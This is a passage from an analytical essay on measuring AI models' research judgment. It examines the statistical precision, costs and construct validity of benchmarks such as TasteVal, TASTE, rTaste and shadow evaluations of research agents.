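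Any one task is missing from about a third of the draws and appears more than once in about a quarter. Suppose a model has a multiplier of 1x on seven tasks and 100x on the eighth. Its geometric mean is 1.8x, but this falls to 1x in a draw without the eighth task and rises to 3.2x in a draw that includes it twice. Jaffe and Sherburn find that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since resampling the runs changes the result much less.

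A draw that favors the models will usually raise all their multipliers together, so comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise than the individual intervals suggest. The interval for Opus 4.8 was 0.45x to 1.78x when it directed the Coder and 0.38x to 1.80x when it worked alone. If the errors in these two estimates were independent, the interval for their ratio would span a factor of about eight. The published interval, 0.69 to 1.67, spans a factor of 2.4. For the same reason, Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend over time more than the multiplier of any one model.

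With so few tasks, though, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Opus 5.5 completed only seven tasks, and the usual small-sample correction, based on Student's t distribution, would widen its interval from 1.15–4.37 to roughly 0.9–5.7. This is a rough calculation from the published interval, and it assumes that the logarithms of the task multipliers are normally distributed, but it suggests that Opus 5.5's lead over the experts is less certain than the published interval implies.

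The intervals also treat the expert baseline as fixed. With 24 experts across eight tasks, the best run on each task was chosen from the work of three people on average, and another three might have set a higher or lower standard. This matters when comparing models with people, but much less when comparing models with each other, because they are all measured against the same baseline.

### Two failures in two attempts

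The shadow evaluations are at the other extreme, with two graded papers, both rejected. If an agent succeeds with probability p, it fails twice in a row with probability (1 − p)², which equals 5% when p is about 78%. Two failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 78% at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level.

The result also does little to test most of the forecasts that Kirgis and colleagues collected beforehand. If the median forecast of 30% was right, two rejections would happen 49% of the time. If the highest forecast, 95%, was right, they would happen only 0.25% of the time, so that forecast looks wrong. Ruling out a success rate of 30% would take nine failures in a row, and ruling out 10% would take 29. The later Codex run counts as less than a full third attempt because it reused the TabPFN question.

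The grades and logs contain more information than the count of failures. Neither paper's grade was close to 4, the score for a borderline accept, and the logs show how the agents failed.

But an agent that has settled on a bad framing will make several related mistakes, so the decisions in one log are not independent. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations they are worth:

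Effective number = total number ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of decisions per run and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same run. If an evaluator judges 20 decisions in each of two logs and ρ is 0.5, her 40 judgments provide about as much information as four independent ones. The logs are therefore much better evidence of what went wrong in these runs than of how often it would go wrong on other questions.

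### How much 92 pairs can show

TASTE has a larger sample, but its scores are close together. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92), or 5.2 points. Fable 5's 60% is 1.9 standard errors above 50%, very close to the usual threshold for significance.

Fable was also the best of 19 models, and the top score in a large group tends to be partly luck. If all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would have done at least as well as Fable about 40% of the time. That probability would be lower if the models tend to make the same choices. Fable's improvement with more reasoning is also some evidence that its score was not just luck.

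The pairs are not independent either. Baig and colleagues drew them from 50 proposals and used each proposal in up to ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get several pairs wrong. If the 92 pairs carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error is 7.1 points and Fable is only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

Telling two models apart takes more data than telling one model from chance. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about this many independent pairs:

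n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For true scores of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 pairs. With 92 independent pairs, a model would have to score about 79% to be reliably distinguished from one at 60%. All 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, so TASTE can barely separate the best from the worst.

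This calculation assumes that each model judges different pairs. When two models judge the same pairs, some of the noise cancels, as it does for tasks in TasteVal. If one model was right and the other wrong on only 30% of the pairs, about 230 pairs would be enough.

Even 353 pairs would require a lot of expert time. Four researchers spent two and a half hours on each group of five questions, so rating and discussing the 135 proposals took about 90 hours. If no two pairs shared a proposal, they would need 706 proposals, which would take about 470 hours at the same pace, even if every proposal passed the filters that left only 50 of the original 135.

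### What each method costs

The published costs are hard to compare directly because they cover different things:

| Method | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Over 100 hours, plus less than $1,500 in model calls for each main run | Log analysis and model calls, but not GPU time or the experts' reviews |
| TasteVal, Opus 5.5 | $282 per run | Model calls by all the agents, and GPU time at $2.50 an hour |
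| TasteVal, human expert | $9,123 per run | The same, plus pay at $119 an hour |
| rTaste | $15.31 for a single agent or $23.93 for a team, per paper | The agent's model calls, and coding, running and rerunning its five experiments |
| TASTE | About 90 hours | Researchers' time for rating and discussion |
| Replayed decisions | A few model calls per decision | The model's answer and any judging, but not making the records |

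Expert time is the main obstacle to a larger sample in the shadow evaluations. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports over a hundred hours of log reading, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading takes days of work by people who know the question well. Extending the study to 29 questions at the same rate would take about 1,450 hours of log reading alone. A team could save most of that time by reading only a sample of the logs, but would then know less about why the agents failed.

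Opus 5.5's 42 TasteVal runs cost about $11,800. At the same average price, a full set of 48 would cost about $13,500. Better use of cached prompts could lower these costs. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn used it to cut the Researcher's model costs about fivefold without affecting measured performance.

The 24 expert runs cost about $219,000, but Jaffe and Sherburn paid for them once and used them for every model. Spread over the 20 models in the main series, that is about $11,000 per model, close to the cost of testing Opus 5.5.

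A new task is expensive compared with more runs. It takes about 30 hours to design and build, plus at least two expert runs, at a total of about $18,000, before any model attempts it. But if the standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.5, as in the example above, a ninth task lowers the standard error from 0.36 to 0.34, while doubling the runs on the existing tasks would barely change it and would cost another $13,500 per model. Halving the runs to three per task would save about $6,800 per model and raise the standard error only to 0.37. An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend the savings on new tasks, especially if she plans to test many models on them.

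rTaste is far cheaper because its experiments are small and no people grade them. The published costs add up to about $1,630 for the whole study. They leave out the forecasting and novelty judges, as well as 2,472 audits and reviews by language models. If specialists spent half an hour on each of the 412 completed experiments, at the rate TasteVal paid its experts, the bill would be about $24,500, or 15 times the published total.

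The cost of an rTaste trial also depends heavily on the model. According to Kanke, the cost of proposing experiments varied about a hundredfold between models, while the cost of coding and running them varied only about twofold. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol produced 30 sound, valuable and new experiments per $100, compared with 9 for Fable 5.1.

Replaying recorded decisions is cheap, but creating the records can be expensive. Anthropic could use sessions its researchers had already completed, while the cases in Sci∏vot took about six months of supervision by senior researchers. Those 248 cases come from only 26 projects. If the correlation between cases in the same project is even 0.1, they provide about as much information as 130 independent cases. Asking a model about more decisions from the same projects costs almost nothing, but it adds less information than finding new projects.

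## Whether the methods measure the same ability

More projects, runs and raters make a score more precise, but they can't show whether two scores measure the same thing. TasteVal, TASTE, rTaste and the shadow evaluations are all meant to measure a model's research judgment, but they test it in very different ways. Psychologists have a similar problem with personality, because they can't observe it directly to check a questionnaire against it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces their answer to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl on construct validity and applies it to language models.

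### Agreement, difference and prediction

If two tests measure the same ability, they should rank agents in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less closely with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Their scores should also predict how well agents do later, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, calls predictive validity.

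Two tests can agree for the wrong reason. If experts grade both an agent's ideas and its code, an agent that writes well may get high marks for both. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several abilities by several methods each, to find out whether scores follow the ability or the method. Suppose evaluators measure how well a group of agents choose experiments and how well they code, using an expert grade and an automatic score for each. The correlations might follow either of these patterns:

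| Pair of measurements | Scores follow the ability | Scores follow the method |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing (expert grade) and choosing (automatic score) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Choosing (expert grade) and coding (expert grade) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Choosing (expert grade) and coding (automatic score) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the second pattern, a high grade for choosing experiments mostly means that the experts like the agent's work in general.

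In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark by the concept it was meant to measure. Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as reasoning, often ranked the models no more similarly than benchmarks with different labels did. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks with the same label. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

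Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is bad, because two teams may define the same word differently and each measure their own version well. This could easily happen with research taste, since Kanke's definition excludes interpreting results, while Jaffe and Sherburn's includes it.

### One model under three methods

Claude Opus 4.8 has results from three of the methods:

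| | TasteVal | TASTE | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.84x | 55% | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |
| Standard | Best expert on each task (1x) | Other researchers (77%) | A paper worthy of a leading conference |
| What the model decides | Which experiment to run next | Which of two proposals is better | Nearly everything after the question |
| Feedback | A score for each submission | None | Reviews of drafts by AI systems |
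| Ground truth | Score on hidden test data | Expert preference | Expert grade |

The model was close to the experts on TasteVal, but on TASTE it was within two standard deviations of chance, and reviewers rejected both of its papers. Different standards explain part of this gap. The TasteVal experts had 40 GPU hours, while the reviewers were authors who had spent months on the same questions. Someone who matched the TasteVal experts could still write a paper that NeurIPS would reject.

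The methods also test different parts of judgment. Opus 4.8 may be good at choosing the next experiment but poor at comparing whole proposals, or at seeing that a project isn't good enough yet. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that their agents could not tell when they had adequately solved a problem. Both agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with more than half of their money unspent. This weakness would not show up in TasteVal, because its rules keep a model working until the budget runs out.

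Feedback may also matter, because a model that chooses a bad experiment in TasteVal soon sees a low score and can try something else. Kirgis and colleagues cite other tasks with a fixed metric, including training small language models, on which agents have beaten human experts. But when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 still kept 49% and 40% of their multipliers. If Opus 4.8 kept a similar share, it would be about 0.4 times as efficient as the best experts, so the lack of a score probably doesn't fully explain two clear rejections.

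A third possibility is that the ground truths disagree. A model that recognized which proposal would work better would still lose marks on TASTE whenever the researchers preferred the other one. This could explain part of the low TASTE score, but it explains the rejections poorly, because the reviewers found faults that have little to do with preference, such as concluding from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

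The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because both estimates are noisy. The 95% interval for the TASTE score runs from about 45% to 65%, and the interval for the TasteVal multiplier runs from 0.45x to 1.78x. Opus 4.8 could therefore be half as efficient as the best experts and somewhat better than chance at judging proposals. The TASTE score also depends on the prompt. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 scored 40% without the scoring guide they had given the researchers and 55% with it. Still, noise can't easily explain the gap between 55% and the researchers' 77%.

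No single model can show whether two tests agree, because that depends on how they rank several models. Seven models took both TasteVal and TASTE. The table shows the four of them that Baig and colleagues examined most closely:

| | TasteVal compute multiplier | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59% |

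The rank correlation is −0.4, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Four models are far too few to conclude that the tests generally rank models differently.

TASTE may not rank models well enough to agree with anything. The scores of its 19 models span 19 points, which is about what they would have spanned on average if all 19 had guessed independently. Some of the differences may still be real, because models that judge the same pairs tend to make the same mistakes, which narrows the spread that chance alone would produce. But an unreliable ranking limits the correlation that anyone can observe:

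Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If it were 0.8 for TasteVal and 0.2 for TASTE, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.4 even if both tests measured exactly the same ability.

### Newer models on TasteVal and rTaste

Three newer models took both TasteVal and rTaste:

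| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal: compute multiplier | 2.30 | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| rTaste: sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, alone | 3.33 | 2.43 | 2.57 |
| The same, as a team | 3.14 | 2.86 | 3.29 |
| Proposals that are non-obvious and go beyond the paper | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| Sound experiments with informative evidence, alone | 87% | 67% | 55% |
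| The same, as a team | 72% | 80% | 55% |
| Brier score for forecasts of everyone's experiments (lower is better) | 0.181 | 0.192 | 0.179 |

The last row comes from fresh copies of each model, which all forecast the same experiments.

The order of the three models changes from row to row. Only one of the six rTaste measures, informative evidence when working alone, puts them in the same order as TasteVal. Three models can come in six different orders, so one match in six is expected by chance. The TasteVal intervals also overlap heavily, so even the order in the first row is uncertain.

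Astra is far ahead in non-obvious proposals, the largest difference in the table. Kanke concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a kind of experiment. Someone who wanted unusual follow-ups to a new paper would probably choose Astra, and someone with a fixed target and few GPU hours would choose Opus 5.5.

Strong models are hard to separate on any test. TasteVal and rTaste would probably agree much more if evaluators added the weaker models GPT-4 and o1 to the comparison, because weak models do badly at nearly everything. But that agreement might reflect general capability rather than research judgment.

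### TasteVal and general capability

Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multipliers of the 17 frontier models against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. They fitted one line up to the release of GPT-5.2 and another after it. Together the lines account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier (R² = 0.95), but two lines based on release date alone account for 96%. The close fit with ECI is therefore weak evidence that TasteVal mostly repeats the index.

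Any two scores that rise over the same years will fit each other well. Suppose newer models are better at both arithmetic and drawing, but a model that is unusually good at arithmetic for its age is no more likely than others to be good at drawing. The R² between the two skills is then the product of each skill's R² with the release date:

R² (arithmetic and drawing) = R² (arithmetic and date) × R² (drawing and date)

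If the date accounts for 90% of the variation in both arithmetic and drawing skill, arithmetic skill will appear to account for 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the variation in drawing skill, but this doesn't show that the two skills are the same.

The same formula gives a rough test of TasteVal. A single line fitted to release date accounts for 82% of the variation in the multiplier. A shared trend alone could therefore give the index an R² of at most 0.82, and its actual R² is 0.85. The index may contain slightly more information about TasteVal than the date does, but with 17 models a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance, or could arise because both scores began rising faster at about the same time.

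Comparing models released around the same time would be more informative. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 both came out in the summer of 2026, and Opus 5's multiplier is 2.9 times Kimi K3's. The multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so if TasteVal measured only what the index measures, Opus 5 should lead by about seven points on the index. Given the uncertainty in the 4.6 figure, that lead could be anywhere from about 5 to 13 points. Evaluators would need many such pairs to test whether models that are ahead of their contemporaries on one measure are also ahead on the other.

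The relation between the two measures has also changed. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. If TasteVal only measured general capability in different units, that rate should have stayed the same. The change could mean research judgment began to improve faster than other abilities. But it may partly reflect how the compute multiplier works, since final scores show no clear acceleration.

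Kearns found a similar problem in the scores of models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Statistical methods that psychologists developed to study human intelligence produced one dominant factor, which looked like a general ability but seemed to be mainly a proxy for the models' size. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from ability and allows for measurement error. This model fitted the scores better by standard measures and removed the dominant factor. Researchers studying research judgment could separate release date or training compute from ability in the same way and examine what remains.

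Judgment probably depends on general capability, so a close relation between the two would not make TasteVal invalid. It would make TasteVal less useful to someone who already has the index and only wants to rank models. A forecaster would still need TasteVal, or something like it, to estimate how many GPU hours better judgment saves, which the index can't do.

### Predicting success on real projects

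Predictive validity, or how well test scores predict performance in real research, matters most to a laboratory that wants to use a test to decide what to delegate to an agent. The published designs mostly do not establish it. Jaffe and Sherburn assume, but do not test, that progress on TasteVal carries over to frontier research. A high score on TASTE would show only that a model can predict researchers' opinions.

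The execution study by Si and colleagues came closer to testing prediction, though it tested human ratings rather than models' scores. In most cases, ratings of the proposals only weakly predicted ratings of the finished projects. Expert preference may therefore be a poor guide to success, and a model that matched it perfectly would predict success no better.

Shadow evaluations resemble a real project more than the other methods do, so evaluators could check whether cheaper tests predict shadow evaluation grades. So far, the models' grades have differed too little to do this. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have TasteVal multipliers of 0.84x and 0.59x, but both failed their shadow evaluations.

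Two existing collections of proposals would suit a predictive study. Each agent in rTaste had to name the larger study that a successful small experiment would justify. Researchers could run a sample of those larger studies, including some that the reviewers advised against, and check whether the highly rated ones turned out better. Baig and colleagues started from 93 human proposals for four-month projects. Models could rate those proposals without seeing any results, and evaluators could compare the ratings with how the projects turned out, though only for the proposals that someone pursued.

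### One ability or several

A practical reason to treat research judgment as a single ability is that forecasting models need one number for how quickly taste improves, and averaging many measurements makes that number more reliable. The components of judgment also depend on each other. An agent that misreads a result will choose a worse next experiment, and one that can't predict results will waste its budget. Jaffe and Sherburn take a version of this view when they assume that the components they don't measure, such as choosing a problem, improve at the same rate as the one they measure.

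A single score can also be useful when its parts are unrelated. A decathlon total ranks athletes fairly well even though throwing a discus and running 1,500 metres have little in common. But the decathlon's organizers chose the ten events and their points in advance, and there is no agreement on which decisions a research judgment score should include or how much each should count.

An average can hide the weakness that makes a project fail. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent chooses a good question, designs a sound test and stops at the right time, and success at each is independent of the others. One agent gets them right 90%, 90% and 20% of the time, and another gets each right 67% of the time. Both average 67%, but the first succeeds in 16% of projects and the second in 30%. But the first would be the better assistant for a supervisor who decided when to stop, since together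 they might succeed in about 80% of projects.

The evidence so far favors reporting the components separately. In rTaste, Astra proposed far more unusual experiments than Opus 5.5, but its sound experiments gave informative evidence less often. The agents also produced many good proposals but were not clearly good at ranking them. Kanke argues that examining an existing paper and proposing new research are different capabilities, so evaluators should measure them separately. The differences in rTaste may not hold up, because they come from one study of six models, and the experiments were judged by language models, including two of the six.

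But a profile splits the data among its components, which makes each score noisier, and with enough components nearly every model will score highest on at least one. Evaluators must also be able to tell the components apart. In the shadow evaluations, the coauthors read the same logs and could not agree on whether a lack of creativity or poor judgment had caused the failures.

### A study that could decide

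To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same agents on the same projects by several methods. They could take 24 small research questions from unpublished work, with experiments cheap enough to repeat, and measure each component twice. Coding skill would serve as a comparison:

| Component | Expert judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between proposals | Experts pick the better one without seeing results | A fixed coding agent carries out both |
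| Designing an experiment | Experts rate the design | Repeated runs show how often it gives the right answer |
| Interpreting a result | Experts judge the agent's conclusion | A larger experiment confirms or contradicts it |
| Deciding whether to stop | Experts judge the decision from the record so far | Someone continues the direction with a full budget |
| Coding (for comparison) | Experts review the code | Hidden tests check it |

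The researchers would then remove the effects of general capability and release date and compare the correlations that remain. If research judgment is one ability, an expert's rating of an agent's designs should still help predict how its stopping decisions turn out, and should be less useful for predicting the quality of its code. If the components are separate, the two measurements in each row should correlate with each other but not with those in other rows. If all the expert judgments correlate with each other but not with the outcomes, the scores depend more on the measurement method than on the ability being measured.

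The number of agents would limit the study more than the number of projects. With 12 agents, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.87, which is so wide that it would hardly show whether the methods measure one ability or several. With 30 agents, the interval is 0.31 to 0.79. Models from one developer may share strengths and weaknesses, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole model families instead of single models.

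Running 30 agents once on each of 24 projects, in the style of TasteVal, would cost about $200,000 at Opus 5.5's average price, before any pay for experts. A much cheaper first step would be to give TASTE to Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Astra. Each model would answer 368 questions, covering 92 pairs in both orders and with two prompts. Ten models would then have scores on both TASTE and TasteVal, and three of them would also have rTaste results.
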